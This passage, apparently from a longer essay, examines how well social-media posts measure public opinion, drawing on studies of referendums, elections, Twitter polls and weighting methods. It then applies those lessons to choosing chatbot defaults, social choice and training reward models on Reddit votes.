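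Conventional polls were also inaccurate on the referendum. *Why Do Polls Fail?* (2021) quotes the British Polling Council's finding that all seven of its members who published a final poll overstated support for Remain. A YouGov poll on the day put Remain at 52%, which was also the wrong winner, but its error of about four points was roughly a quarter of the error in the tweets.

Italy voted on changes to its constitution in December 2016. Bindi, Colombi and colleagues (2018), in *Political Discussion and Leanings on Twitter*, collected 6.9 million tweets by 266,437 users. They labelled 1,150 tweets by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest with an estimated accuracy of 86%. It found about 1.7 million tweets against the changes and 0.5 million in favour. Of the tweets that took a side, 77% opposed the changes, compared with 59% of voters.

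Bindi and colleagues then counted users instead of tweets. Each day they scored each user −1 for No, 0 for neutral or 1 for Yes, based on the user's recent tweets, with older tweets counting for less. The average score closely tracked the polls (a correlation of 0.88). Near the end it was −0.15, compared with −0.07 in the polls and −0.12 in the result. The tweets came closer to the result than the polls did, although the researchers had not reweighted the users to resemble the population.

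This success is hard to interpret because the score combines how many users took a side with how those users split. An average of −0.15 could mean that every user took a side and 57.5% said No, or that only a quarter took a side and 80% of those said No. The official result is −0.18 among people who voted, and −0.12 only if the third of the electorate who stayed at home count as neutral. The estimate therefore matched the result partly because neutral users moved the Twitter score toward zero by about as much as non-voters moved the official one. There is no general reason for the shares of neutral users and non-voters to match, and the share of neutral users depends on how quickly the researchers assumed that a user's opinion fades.

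Low turnout also makes it harder to judge estimates from posts against the results of a vote. *A User Modeling Pipeline for Studying Polarized Political Events in Social Media* (2018) compares such estimates with the results of referendums in Catalonia and in the Italian region of Lombardy. The estimates had the right direction for both regions and for Barcelona, but they were far from the official figures, and the estimate for Milan had the wrong direction. Most registered voters in both regions did not vote, and the researchers suggest that many opponents were boycotting the referendums. If so, the posts may have included the views of opponents who did not vote, and some of the apparent error would come from their absence from the official results.

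### Losers with more posts

Simple counts of posts on X can be a very poor guide to election results. In New Jersey's 2025 election for governor, the Republican Jack Ciattarelli ran against the Democrat Mikie Sherrill. *X versus reality* (Benton, Luo and Choi, 2025) counted 230,277 posts about Ciattarelli and 108,640 about Sherrill in a week of late October. On election day there were nearly five times as many posts about him as about her, and commercial software rated the posts about him as more positive, but he lost by nearly 14 points.

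Polls also missed the size of Sherrill's win, having suggested an extremely close race. But the October posts put Ciattarelli, the loser, ahead by 36 points. Benton and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suggest that foreign accounts, bots, a determined minority of supporters or the platform's ranking of posts may have contributed.

The same researchers repeated the exercise for Hungary's April 2026 election in a follow-up also called *X versus Reality*. In the month around the vote, 4,155,106 posts mentioned the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and 798,038 mentioned his challenger, Péter Magyar, but Magyar's party won. Many of the posts about Orbán might have been attacks, so the researchers used software to score the sentiment of 10,000 posts about each man. The two sets received similar scores.

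These studies test a crude method, since a post that names a candidate need not support him and its author may not be able to vote. Orbán was famous far beyond Hungary, so many of the people naming him probably lived elsewhere. "Magyar" is also the Hungarian word for "Hungarian", so the search for the challenger must have collected some unrelated posts. Carefully judging the stance of posts by Hungarian voters might still have worked. But the results do show that a developer should not treat the number of posts praising a chatbot's behaviour, or complaining about it, as a measure of how many people agree.

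### Why matching the census may not be enough

The obvious remedy is poststratification, which pollsters use routinely. It reweights a sample so that its groups match their known shares of the population. If young men make up 40% of posters but only 15% of adults, each young man's opinion counts for less. This works if the people in each group who post hold the same mix of views as those who don't.

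The town's car ban is a case where they don't. Suppose the town has equal numbers of younger men, younger women, older men and older women. Men post twice as often as women, and younger people post twice as often as older people. In every group, supporters of the ban are also three times as likely to post as opponents.

| Group (2,500 adults each) | True support | Supporters who post | Opponents who post | Support among posters |
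|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 60% | 180 of 1,500 | 40 of 1,000 | 82% |
| Younger women | 60% | 90 of 1,500 | 20 of 1,000 | 82% |
| Older men | 20% | 30 of 500 | 40 of 2,000 | 43% |
| Older women | 20% | 15 of 500 | 20 of 2,000 | 43% |

True support is 40%, but 315 of the 435 posters (72%) are in favour. Giving each of the four groups a quarter of the weight lowers the estimate to 62%. This removes the error caused by younger people posting more, but leaves a 22-point error caused by supporters posting more. The weighted sample matches the census exactly on age and sex, so the council could not tell from it that most residents oppose the ban.

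Weighting by more detailed groups would help only if those groups accounted for why supporters post more. If cyclists post more, whatever they think of the ban, then weighting by cycling as well would remove the remaining error, but the council would need to know which posters cycle and how many residents do. If people post because they support the ban, only weighting by opinion would fully correct the estimate, and that requires knowing the share of residents who support the ban, which is what the council was trying to find out. In terms of Meng's formula, weighting has to reduce the correlation between holding a view and appearing in the data to almost zero.

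### Weighting Twitter users to match a survey

Propensity weighting can use many characteristics at once. The researcher combines the biased sample with a better one and estimates, for each kind of person, the probability *p* that someone of that kind in the combined data came from the biased sample. In a common version, each person in the biased sample then receives this weight:

weight = (1 − p) / p

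Suppose the combined data contain 60 young liberals from Twitter and 40 from a probability sample. Then *p* is 0.6, and each young liberal from Twitter gets a weight of 0.67. If the data also contain 10 older conservatives from Twitter and 90 from the probability sample, each of those 10 gets a weight of 9. After weighting, the Twitter group counts as 40 young liberals and 90 older conservatives, the same as the probability sample.

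Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026), in *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*, tested this approach for RAND, an American research organisation. In 2022 they gave the same survey to a probability sample and a group of Twitter users, and analysed 1,972 and 822 respondents respectively. The Twitter users were younger and better educated, had lower incomes, and gave more liberal answers on a range of political questions. After the researchers weighted the Twitter users by demographics, political ideology, and measures of their psychology and relationship with technology, the two samples agreed on 25 of 27 attitudes.

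That is strong evidence that a biased sample of Twitter users can be useful. But agreement here probably means that any remaining difference was too small to be statistically significant. With samples of this size, a difference of about four points on an evenly split question could go undetected, and even larger differences might too, because weighting makes the Twitter figures less precise. Estimates with this accuracy are good enough for many decisions about a chatbot, but not for one on which the public is closely divided.

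The more important limit is that these Twitter users answered survey questions and reported their own age and ideology, which a developer collecting posts would have to guess. Pollard and colleagues corrected for who was in the Twitter sample, but they didn't have to correct for which of those people would have posted about each subject or how a stranger would have interpreted the posts.

### Correcting polls on Twitter

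Any Twitter user can attach a poll to a tweet for others to vote in, which avoids the problem of interpreting posts. Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls*, collected 1,753 such polls from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, with about a million votes in total. The median Twitter poll gave Donald Trump about 60% in each election, while conventional polls put him behind.

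The 15% of polls with the most votes were even less accurate, with median support for Trump of 69% in 2016 and 86% in 2020. Polls spread through retweets, and the people who retweeted these polls were mostly conservative, so a poll that reached more people often reached more conservatives.

Twitter keeps poll votes anonymous, so the researchers used the people who retweeted or liked a poll as stand-ins for its voters. They used one program to estimate each person's age and sex from their name, profile text and photograph, and another to estimate their politics from the accounts they followed. A person checked a sample of these estimates and judged 88% to 93% of them correct, depending on the characteristic.

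To correct the bias, the researchers first compared polls to see how their results varied with the people taking part. In 2020, for example, polls in which the share of Republicans was ten points higher and the share of moderates ten points lower tended to show about 3.8 points more support for Trump. The researchers then calculated what a poll would have shown if its participants had matched the electorate in age, sex, ideology and type of state. These estimates were within 0.9 points of the 2016 result and 1.9 points of the 2020 result.

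The researchers had used only polls with at least 50 votes. To check that the result didn't depend on this threshold, they varied it, and the error mostly stayed between one and four points as long as they had at least 100 polls. But the corrected figures for particular groups, such as older voters or moderates, were wrong by eight to ten points on average. Errors in different groups must have partly cancelled out in the total. A developer who wanted to know how older people would react to a default could not have relied on these estimates, even though the overall figure was very accurate.

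The study took its description of the electorate from exit polls, which survey people who have just voted, so no forecaster would have had those figures before election day. American exit polls are also usually reweighted to match the official count, so the weights may have carried some information about the result into the estimate. The study shows that the bias was regular enough to correct afterwards, but not that anyone could have corrected it in advance.

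### Bought votes

Some votes in Twitter polls may not have come from real participants. Twitter shows the public one vote count and the poll's author another, and the two can differ. According to UMass Amherst, where much of this research took place, the Polish state broadcaster TVP INFO noticed such a gap in its own poll about a presidential debate in 2020. The broadcaster claimed that 19,539 of the 35,202 public votes had come from troll farms, businesses that sell fake activity on social media.

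To test whether the gap between a Twitter poll's public and private vote counts reflects purchased votes, the researchers ran their own poll with animals as candidates and bought votes in it. The gap closely matched the number of votes they had bought. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, who led the work, cautions that without access to Twitter's code, the team can't confirm that every vote in such a gap was purchased.

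In *Election Polls on Social Media*, Scarano and colleagues applied this test to American polls from 2020. They asked 984 poll authors for their private counts, but only a handful replied. The polls they could check had about 50% more questionable votes before the election than after it, which suggests that somebody wanted to make a candidate look popular while that could still affect the result.

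Weighting is a poor defence against purchased votes, because they have no age, sex or ideology to weight by and the buyer can choose which option they support. They are also cheap enough for a research team to buy them for a joke poll about a walrus. A poll on how chatbots should behave might attract less interference than a presidential election, but AI companies and their critics both have reasons to want a particular answer.

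### A language model as pollster

Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, used a language model to turn ordinary posts into something like a survey. He searched X for people who had recently posted about the 2024 US presidential candidates, and for people posting about other popular topics that day, to include some who were less interested in politics. He gave GPT-4o each account's profile, picture and recent posts. The model first filtered out organisations, bots and people outside the United States, then estimated each remaining person's age, sex, race, income, 2020 vote and likely 2024 vote.

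Cerina set quotas so that no type of person would dominate the sample. He then used multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates how each type of person will vote, using data from similar types when the sample contains few people of that type. The method then averages these estimates for each state, weighting them by how common each type is there. The types were defined partly by how people had voted in 2020.

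The final poll covered about 1,050 users in late October 2024. It gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 states, counting Washington, DC, as a state. Cerina published his five polls during the campaign, which answers Gayo-Avello's complaint that nobody predicts in advance. On average, the errors were about as large as a typical pollster's and smaller than those of some well-known pollsters.

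Much of the score of 50 out of 51 could have been predicted from the 2020 results, however. Assuming that each state would vote as it did in 2020 would have got 45 right. In the six states that changed hands, Joe Biden's winning margin in 2020 had ranged from 0.2 points in Georgia to 2.8 in Michigan. Cerina's poll estimated that the national margin had moved 2.5 points towards Trump. Moving every state by that amount from its 2020 result would have flipped all six except Michigan, and also scored 50 out of 51. The posts were therefore useful mainly for estimating the approximate size of the national shift, since the 2020 results could have supplied almost everything else.

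The poll did less well on details that the 2020 results couldn't supply. It failed to rank the seven most competitive states correctly, and only 61% of the state results fell inside intervals that should have contained 90% of them. Conventional polls showed that Hispanic voters had moved about 19 points towards Trump since 2020, but Cerina's poll showed a shift of only one point. He thinks the language model relied on stereotypes and may have classified conservative Hispanic users as white. The poll also greatly overestimated support for minor candidates, perhaps because they were polling well when the model's training ended in October 2023.

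Stereotypes are a particular danger with this kind of correction, because the model infers both a person's characteristics and their opinion from the same posts. If a model associates old age with disliking chatbots, it will tend to classify people who complain about chatbots as old, and people who seem old as disliking chatbots. Weighting by age will then amplify the stereotype instead of correcting for who posts.

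### Asking people about their contacts

A different approach is to ask people who they think will win, instead of the usual polling question of how they will vote. *Dynamics of Social Networks* (2022) cites an analysis of US presidential elections from 1952 to 2008 in which asking who would win was substantially more accurate. One explanation is that people's answers draw on what they know about their friends, so each respondent stands for many voters. Respondents may also have read the polls, so the method could be less accurate on a question that nobody has polled.

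*What Do Your Friends Think?* (2018) develops the idea by choosing people based on their position in the network and asking them about their contacts. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019) adapted the approach to Twitter in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*. They favoured users who followed many accounts, because those users see more of the network, and calculated the share of each user's followed accounts that had a given characteristic.

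They tested this on 5,409 Twitter users for whom they already knew who followed whom and who had used each of 500 hashtags. They simulated small polls of 25 users and measured the average squared error, which combines two kinds of mistake:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Asking 25 random users whether they have used a hashtag gives an unbiased but very erratic estimate. If 2% of all users have used it, 60% of such samples will contain nobody who has. Asking about the accounts they follow gives a much steadier estimate, but a biased one, because popular accounts appear in many people's feeds. For example, 3.1% of users had tweeted #ferguson, the hashtag about protests over a police shooting in Missouri, but on average 12.1% of the accounts that a user followed had done so. For most hashtags, the gain in steadiness outweighed the bias, and the new method had the smallest error.

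This makes estimates steadier, but a developer reading millions of posts already has a very steady estimate, and almost all of its error is bias. Alipourfard and colleagues also describe an unbiased version, but it requires a random draw from a network that the researcher can see in full.

Homophily causes a further problem if the people questioned are a biased sample. In the earlier version of the town, two-thirds of posters supported the car ban, as did 85% of supporters' contacts but only 10% of opponents' contacts. If the council asked posters about their contacts instead of themselves, its estimate would fall only from 67% to 60% (2/3 × 85% + 1/3 × 10%), still far above the true 40%. Without homophily, the estimate would be exactly 40%, however biased the choice of posters.

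Homophily is more helpful for guessing the views of people who never post. Suppose the council assigns each silent resident the view of one randomly chosen contact who does post. Supporters are still three times as likely to post as opponents, so this method would correctly label 94% of silent supporters but mislabel 25% of silent opponents. It would put support among silent residents at 52%, when the true figure is 39%. Using several contacts for each resident would be more accurate. But opponents would more often have no contacts who post, and the council would have to leave out anyone without such contacts or guess their views.

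The method also assumes that silent people resemble their talkative contacts as much as talkative people resemble each other, which can't be confirmed from the posts. Alipourfard and colleagues did not try to infer anyone's views this way. Even inferring the views of every silent user would leave out people who don't use the platform. The study of French X users included people who never posted, and its users still differed from the public.

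### Where the corrections got their information

All the corrections that worked used outside information closely related to the answer. Pollard and colleagues used a probability sample of people who had answered the same 27 questions. Scarano and colleagues used exit polls, and Cerina used the 2020 results. Hendrickx and colleagues corrected the Brexit tweets by merging them with 97 conventional polls. Age, sex and income would have been much easier to obtain, but in each case the researchers also used ideology, past votes or other people's polls.

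Scarano and colleagues again needed outside information to find out whether the correction had worked. Their estimates for the whole electorate and for particular groups came from the same model and looked equally plausible, and only a comparison with the exit polls showed that the group estimates were several times less accurate. The Italian estimate came close without any reweighting, but an observer in 2016 could not have known from the tweets alone that it deserved more trust than the British figures, which had the wrong side winning.

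A correction based on an old benchmark is unreliable because the bias can change within a few years. The skew in the Irish tweets more than halved between 2015 and 2018, and the partisan balance of posting on X reversed between 2020 and 2024. A developer would need to recheck the correction often, on the same platform and on questions close to the one at issue. There are no elections on how a chatbot should behave, so the developer would have to check against a survey of a probability sample. But a developer who pays for such a survey can use it to ask people about the chatbot directly, which leaves posts useful only for suggesting what may have changed since the last survey.

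## Which parts of the reasoning carry over from a ballot to an AI system's values?

In the Irish referendums, tweets were good for sorting users into camps but a poor measure of each camp's share of the public. This was despite favourable conditions for reading opinion from posts, since everyone was arguing about the same question before the same deadline.

### Ballots and defaults compared

The table compares the referendums with a typical question about a default: whether a chatbot should suggest seeing a doctor when a user mentions a symptom.

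| Feature | Irish referendums | Doctor suggestions | Does the inference carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Linked users had a similar tone | Probably the same, if people argue about it publicly | Survives |
| Options | Yes or no | Several, depending on the situation | Weakens, and fails if no option has a majority |
| Population | A legal register of voters | No agreed population | Fails until someone chooses one |
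| Familiarity | A long public campaign | Most people have never considered it | Weakens |
| Influence on opinion | The ballot paper persuaded nobody | The chatbot may persuade its users | Weakens |
| Check on errors | An official count | None | Fails without a good survey |

The finding that linked users resemble each other is the most likely to carry over. Researchers have observed it in general happiness as well as in referendum debates, and illustrators who resent image generators probably follow other illustrators. But users form camps around whatever they are already arguing about. Those who post about AI might split neatly into admirers and critics of AI companies, and a user's camp would reveal little about whether that user wants an AI system to mention doctors.

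A referendum also reduces a subject to two answers before anyone votes. Whether an AI system should send a user to the doctor may depend on whether the symptom is serious, whether the user is an adult and whether the user asked for a short answer. Those three facts combine in eight ways, and a rule has to give a yes or no for each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Someone who posts "stop sending me to the doctor over a mosquito bite" rules out at most half of them.

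With more than two options, there may be no majority. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. If we apply the example to the doctor question, 23 people rank three defaults: suggesting a doctor (A), answering without mentioning one (B), and asking whether the user wants medical advice (C). Four people rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

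Majorities then prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10), and C to A (15 to 8). A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its votes. C wins under the Borda count, a points system, and B wins under a method that disregards the narrowest majority. A developer with perfect data on all 23 people would still have to choose a voting method, and that choice would decide the default.

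Conitzer and colleagues also warn that combining people's judgements can lead to logically inconsistent conclusions. Suppose a third of people want warnings on chatbots' health advice because they think it is risky and that risky advice calls for a warning. Another third agree that it is risky but think adults don't need warnings. The rest think risky advice calls for a warning but consider chatbots' health advice safe. Two-thirds then believe the advice is risky, two-thirds believe risky advice calls for a warning, and two-thirds oppose warnings. A developer who asked only about the first two beliefs would add warnings, while one who asked directly about warnings would leave them out.

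By the day of the vote, the Irish campaigns had given most people a reason to take a side, but nobody campaigns over an AI system's suggestions to see a doctor. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on kidney allocation that examined how people can become indecisive when their answers have moral implications. Undecided people probably post less, and readers rarely recognise them as undecided, so posts will make opinion look more settled than it is.

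A chatbot can also change the views of the people who judge it. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. In another study they cite, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information. If a chatbot keeps recommending doctors and this convinces its users that the recommendation is wise, the approval in later posts will be partly a result of the chatbot's own default.

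The lack of an official count is the most serious difference. A developer whose estimate of support for a default is as wrong as the one based on tweets might not discover the error for years.

### A minority of 38% that looks like 8%

Suppose a company's chatbot brings up earlier conversations without being asked. When a man who once discussed his divorce with it asks for a recipe, it offers him one for a single serving. Suppose also that 62% of users like this default and 38% object, while social-media posts favour it by 92% to 8%. These proportions come from the marriage debate, so an error of this size has happened at least once.

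The company concludes that nearly everyone is happy and offers no way to turn the reminders off. It is right about what the majority wants, and in a referendum that would be enough, because 92% support and 62% support lead to the same outcome. But a company doesn't have to choose one setting for everyone. It could, for example, ask each user once whether they want the chatbot to mention old conversations.

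Suppose that answering the question causes each user one unit of annoyance, and that unwanted reminders cause each objector five. If the company relies on the posts, it expects the reminders to cause 8 × 5 = 40 units of annoyance per 100 users and the question to cause 100, so it doesn't ask. The reminders actually cause 38 × 5 = 190 units, so asking would have been much better. Under these assumptions, the company should ask whenever more than 20% of users object. The posts led it to the wrong decision even though they correctly reflected the majority's view.

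The share of objectors can even determine which default is best. If each objector dislikes the reminders three times as much as each supporter likes them, and the company adds up gains and losses, it should switch the reminders off once objectors exceed 25%. Per 100 people, a 38% share produces losses of 114 against gains of 62, while at 8% the losses appear to be 24 against gains of 92.

Training a model directly on such data would reproduce the error in the model. Under the reward-model formula, a 62% preference for one response corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, and a 92% preference corresponds to about 2.44. Training would still favour the response most people prefer, but the gap would be about five times as large as it should be.

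Software can also accommodate a minority in a way that a constitution often can't. Ireland could not keep the Eighth Amendment just for the third of voters who wanted it. Conitzer and colleagues suggest creating several AI systems, just as a group choosing a restaurant may do better to split up than to force a minority to eat somewhere they really dislike. But they warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that systems with different goals might conflict. A setting within one chatbot is a milder version of the idea, though the company would want to know roughly how many people need it before paying to build it.

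The company would also want to know which users object. If 30% of users speak a particular language and 90% of them object, while only 16% of everyone else does, the overall figure is still about 38%. The company might then do better to change the default in that language than to ask everybody.

Losing voters at least get an accurate record of their numbers. The official 2015 result included every valid "no" vote, so nobody could plausibly claim that opposition to same-sex marriage had disappeared. Users who object to an AI system's default have no such record, so a company that tells them hardly anyone agrees with them may sincerely believe it.

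### Whose opinion counts?

An estimate is biased only in relation to some population, so a developer has to decide who the public is before asking whether posts represent it. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, considers users, people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report an experience. A developer could also define the public as all citizens, or everyone the system affects.

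Suppose 40% of a country's adults use an image generator. Of these users, 70% think it should imitate living artists on request, compared with 30% of other adults. If 75% of posts support the practice, they overstate support among users by 5 percentage points. Among all adults, support is 46% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30%), so the same posts overstate it by 29 points. Better data can't show which error matters, because that depends on whose opinion should count.

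Users and other citizens seem to differ in their views of AI. Dai describes a talk by the researcher Emma Pierson, who presented polls in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

Counting only users makes sense for defaults that hardly affect anyone else, such as answer length. Even then, the people who post are an uncertain guide to what users want. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of the Reddit forum, calls these people "only a highly-imperfect proxy" for all ChatGPT users.

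Poll respondents can stand in for citizens if the two groups are similar. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay participants up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that it is hard to know how this affects who takes part. Dai therefore advises against reading more than one significant figure into a poll, though that is still precise enough to distinguish 38% from 8%.

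The people affected by an AI system may include many who never use it. Data & Society's *Databite No. 155* quotes the legal scholar Michele Gilman, who defines public participation as giving those most likely to be affected some influence over a system's design and use, including power to make decisions. The divorced man's ex-wife is affected if the chatbot stores his account of her, even if she has never used it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) allows for users' friends and relatives, and for patients whose doctors use AI to take notes. Conitzer and colleagues add that small children and animals might need others to represent them. Under Gilman's definition, part of the public would be missing even if every user posted.

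Self-selection is less of an objection if the public is whoever chooses to report a problem, because nobody expects the reports to show what share of people are satisfied. VAERS, the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination, is one of the models for Dai, Raji and colleagues' proposal. Officials use it to look for problems that occur unusually often with a particular vaccine. For example, COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, but only in younger men. A vote among all vaccinated people on whether they felt well would not have revealed this.

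Bias would then mean that some people are less likely than others to report the same problem. Suppose a fault affects 2% of a chatbot's English-speaking users and 4% of its Polish-speaking users. If half of the affected English speakers report it but only a tenth of the affected Polish speakers do, the developer will hear from 1% of English speakers and 0.4% of Polish speakers, and will wrongly conclude that the fault is more common among English speakers.

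### The case for unequal weight

All these definitions treat public opinion as a count of individual views. The sociologist Herbert Blumer rejected this approach in a 1948 paper, reprinted in *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969). He argued that opinion forms largely through the interaction of groups, such as companies, unions and farmers' organisations, which differ in power and prestige. Legislators and officials encounter it through letters, petitions, lobbying and personal meetings, and they weigh each view by the backing it seems to have. A poll leaves all this out. Someone reading the results can't tell whether a respondent is an archbishop or an itinerant labourer, or whether he will ever act on his opinion.

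Blumer argued that equal counting suits elections because every ballot has the same weight, and that pollsters' success in predicting elections doesn't show that it suits situations in which people have unequal influence. He called the idea that all public opinion should work like a ballot a "normative plea" because it describes how society ought to work, not how it does.

If Blumer is right, the Irish votes may be the wrong standard for judging posts about chatbots. The tweets gave a wrong picture of an electorate in which everyone counted equally, but nobody votes on a chatbot's defaults. A defender of using posts could add that they show who cares enough to complain, while a simple poll counts a mild irritation and a serious grievance equally.

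The study of r/ChatGPT gives this argument some support. OpenAI had reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But posts on the forum about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and using it for mental health support had been growing steadily for more than a year. Dai and colleagues conclude that how often people use ChatGPT for something does not fully show how much that use affects them.

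People can also object at any time by posting. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that the comparison between public input on AI and an election is incomplete, because democratic consent has to continue after the vote. People need a way to withdraw consent once a system is in use, and a survey before release can't give them one.

But Blumer's argument doesn't justify averaging the sentiment of posts. That method also treats people as separate individuals, and it doesn't show which of them speak for an organisation. It gives more weight to people who post often, who may have none of the backing that a union or a church has. Blumer suggested that researchers start with decision-makers and trace the opinions that reach them back to their sources. For a chatbot, that would mean finding out which complaints reached the developer's staff, who sent them and how they gained support.

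He also accepted that polls work well for things people do as individuals, such as buying toothpaste. Deciding whether a chatbot should mention last week's conversation is more like buying toothpaste than like a farmers' campaign. His account better fits rules about AI imitating artists or replacing workers, because those rules set organised interests against each other.

Posts are also an unreliable measure of how strongly people feel. The Reddit researchers explain that posts reflect what users think is worth posting about, which depends on novelty as well as strong feeling. Posts about programming became less common on r/ChatGPT, possibly because using ChatGPT for programming had become routine or because programmers had moved to specialist forums. Neither would mean that programmers had stopped caring about how well ChatGPT worked.

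If stronger language earned people more influence, they would also have a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. Honest ratings would average 5, but if the first person gives it a 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they wanted. Using the median, or middle rating, would remove the incentive in this example, but it would also ignore how strongly the first person feels. A survey could include a question about how much a default bothers each respondent. Respondents might exaggerate as well, but the survey would also reach people with weak feelings.

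### The case for equal standing

Blumer described how opinion influences decisions, but a developer choosing whom to listen to also has to ask how opinion should influence them. *The Citizen as Respondent* (Verba, 1996) starts from the democratic ideal that officials should consider every citizen's needs and preferences equally. Officials can't do this if they hear mainly from people with plenty of time, money and skill.

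Verba and his colleagues had found large differences in such skills. About 90% of Americans with advanced education and professional jobs said they planned meetings and gave presentations, compared with around 5% of workers with a high-school education and lower-status jobs. Verba illustrated the effect of these skills with a story about his own profession. In 1995, a congressman tried to end the National Science Foundation's funding for the social sciences. Social scientists campaigned successfully to save it, and one of the congressman's staff said they certainly knew how to write letters.

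A sample survey is designed to give every citizen an equal chance to take part and an equal voice. Verba thought this mattered most for people who are silent because they lack resources. A night-shift cleaner who cares about chatbots but has no time to post has more reason to complain when others decide than someone who doesn't post because they don't care. A developer who reads posts can't tell the two apart, because neither has written anything.

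Verba admitted that surveys were imperfect, noting that 25% to 30% of people were refusing to take part in some leading American ones. He also observed that active and inactive citizens differ less in their answers to a surveyor's questions than in their needs and the issues that move them to act. A survey could therefore represent everyone equally but ask about the wrong issues, and social-media posts could help its designers choose better questions.

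Equal weight need not be an absolute rule. Social choice theorists call it anonymity, meaning that the result would stay the same if two voters swapped ballots. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers might sometimes depart from it, for example by giving more weight to experienced evaluators, or by not treating people who influenced each other as fully independent. A developer could reasonably pay extra attention to nurses on medical questions, and could publish and defend that choice. When a developer relies on social-media posts, the weights depend on who had time to write and what the platform promoted, and nobody has chosen them for a good reason.

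### What people would think after reflection

Counting everyone's opinion equally doesn't help much if people have barely thought about the question. In *Nation in a Room*, the political scientist James Fishkin explains why even an accurate poll may not capture considered judgements. One person's opinion has so little effect that learning about a policy may not seem worth the effort. People may invent an answer to a question they have never considered. They also tend to talk to others who agree with them.

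Posts have an advantage on the second point, since people who volunteer an opinion are less likely to have made it up to satisfy an interviewer. But posts don't solve the other two problems, and the people who write them often see only one side of a trade-off. A user whose chatbot refuses to discuss medication doses knows the refusal is annoying but doesn't see the teenager the same rule may have protected.

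Fishkin's remedy is a deliberative panel, a recruited group that receives information and discusses a question before giving its view. In McKinsey's *What the people think when they're really thinking*, he describes a local government in China that used one to help choose public works. After discussion, participants prioritized sewage treatment, an environmental plan and a park, and the government built these projects. He says the panel represented the whole population, not just "the more intense groups" or prominent citizens. Supporters of using social-media posts, by contrast, value them because they reveal how strongly people feel.

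Deliberation and equality can conflict. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue that American reforms such as primaries and referendums gave the public more say but unintentionally reduced deliberation. An appeal to considered judgement can also become an excuse for ignoring people. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether "correcting" stated preferences might remove valuable information, or let someone deliberately discard inconvenient feedback. A company could dismiss the 38% who dislike its reminders as people who haven't thought about the benefits.

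*AI and Democratic Publics* makes an objection closer to Blumer's, arguing that scholars have focused too much on deliberation and on choosing participants by lot, and should study the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. This is a good reason to use panels alongside organised groups. A panel usually disperses after giving its view, whereas an illustrators' association can check a year later whether the company kept its promises.

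### Can opinion settle what is right?

Even a developer who knew what every affected person would want after careful thought might not know which default was right. Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution in 1983 with about two-thirds in favour, and removed it in 2018 by almost the same margin. Both counts were accurate, but unless the right answer changed in those 35 years, at least one majority was mistaken.

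Tomašev and colleagues built a model in which people do better when their values fit their social environment, but they recognise that resisting some social processes can be morally necessary. In the model, a user and an AI assistant can stay in close agreement while both fail to adapt to changing circumstances. The user keeps relying on the assistant, so a developer who measured only satisfaction would miss the problem.

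This objection applies to surveys and panels as much as to posts, and it is stronger for some defaults than for others. Answer length is largely a matter of taste, so if nearly everyone prefers short answers, that mostly settles the question. But suppose 80% of users think a chatbot should help a suspicious husband secretly track his wife's phone. Her claim to privacy doesn't weaken as that percentage rises. Similarly, a majority vote would not give OpenAI a good reason to drop its rule against helping people build bombs.

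A developer can't avoid the problem by relying on ethical principles, because people still have to choose them. Conitzer and colleagues describe a possible design in which principles take the place of voters: each principle produces a ranking of the model's possible responses, and a voting rule combines the rankings. People would have to choose the voting rule too. If the developer's staff make these choices alone, the result depends on fewer people's opinions, which doesn't make it more likely to be right.

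A more modest reason to consult the public is that people can accept a fair decision without agreeing with it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes alignment as partly about establishing fair principles for taking people's different values into account. By that standard, the 38% who dislike the chatbot's reminders may not get the default they want, but the company should count them accurately and explain its decision to them. If it thinks they are only 8%, it has miscounted them and probably won't give them an explanation either.

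## Where have social-media signals already shaped AI systems?

Engineers have trained AI models on Reddit votes, ChatGPT users have campaigned on X against the withdrawal of a model, and researchers have used Reddit posts to track what people do with chatbots. The biases that make an estimate of public opinion unreliable matter much more for some of these uses than for others.

### Turning votes into preference data

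Reddit readers vote comments up or down. When two comments answer the same question, an engineer can train a reward model to prefer the one with more votes, without recruiting raters. Anthropic's researchers did this for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They took pairs of Reddit conversations identical except for the last comment, and labelled the version whose last comment had more upvotes as better. This gave them 1.1 million training pairs, and they prepared another 5.8 million from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

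A Reddit comment may have more votes only because more people saw it. Researchers at Stanford tried to correct for this in Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of 385,000 comparisons from 18 Reddit forums. They treated one comment as preferred to another only if it had a higher score despite being posted later. For example, if a reply posted at noon scores 60 and a reply to the same question posted at nine that morning scores 40, readers probably preferred the noon reply, since it had less time to collect votes. If the scores were reversed, the earlier reply's lead might have come from the three extra hours, so the researchers would exclude the pair.

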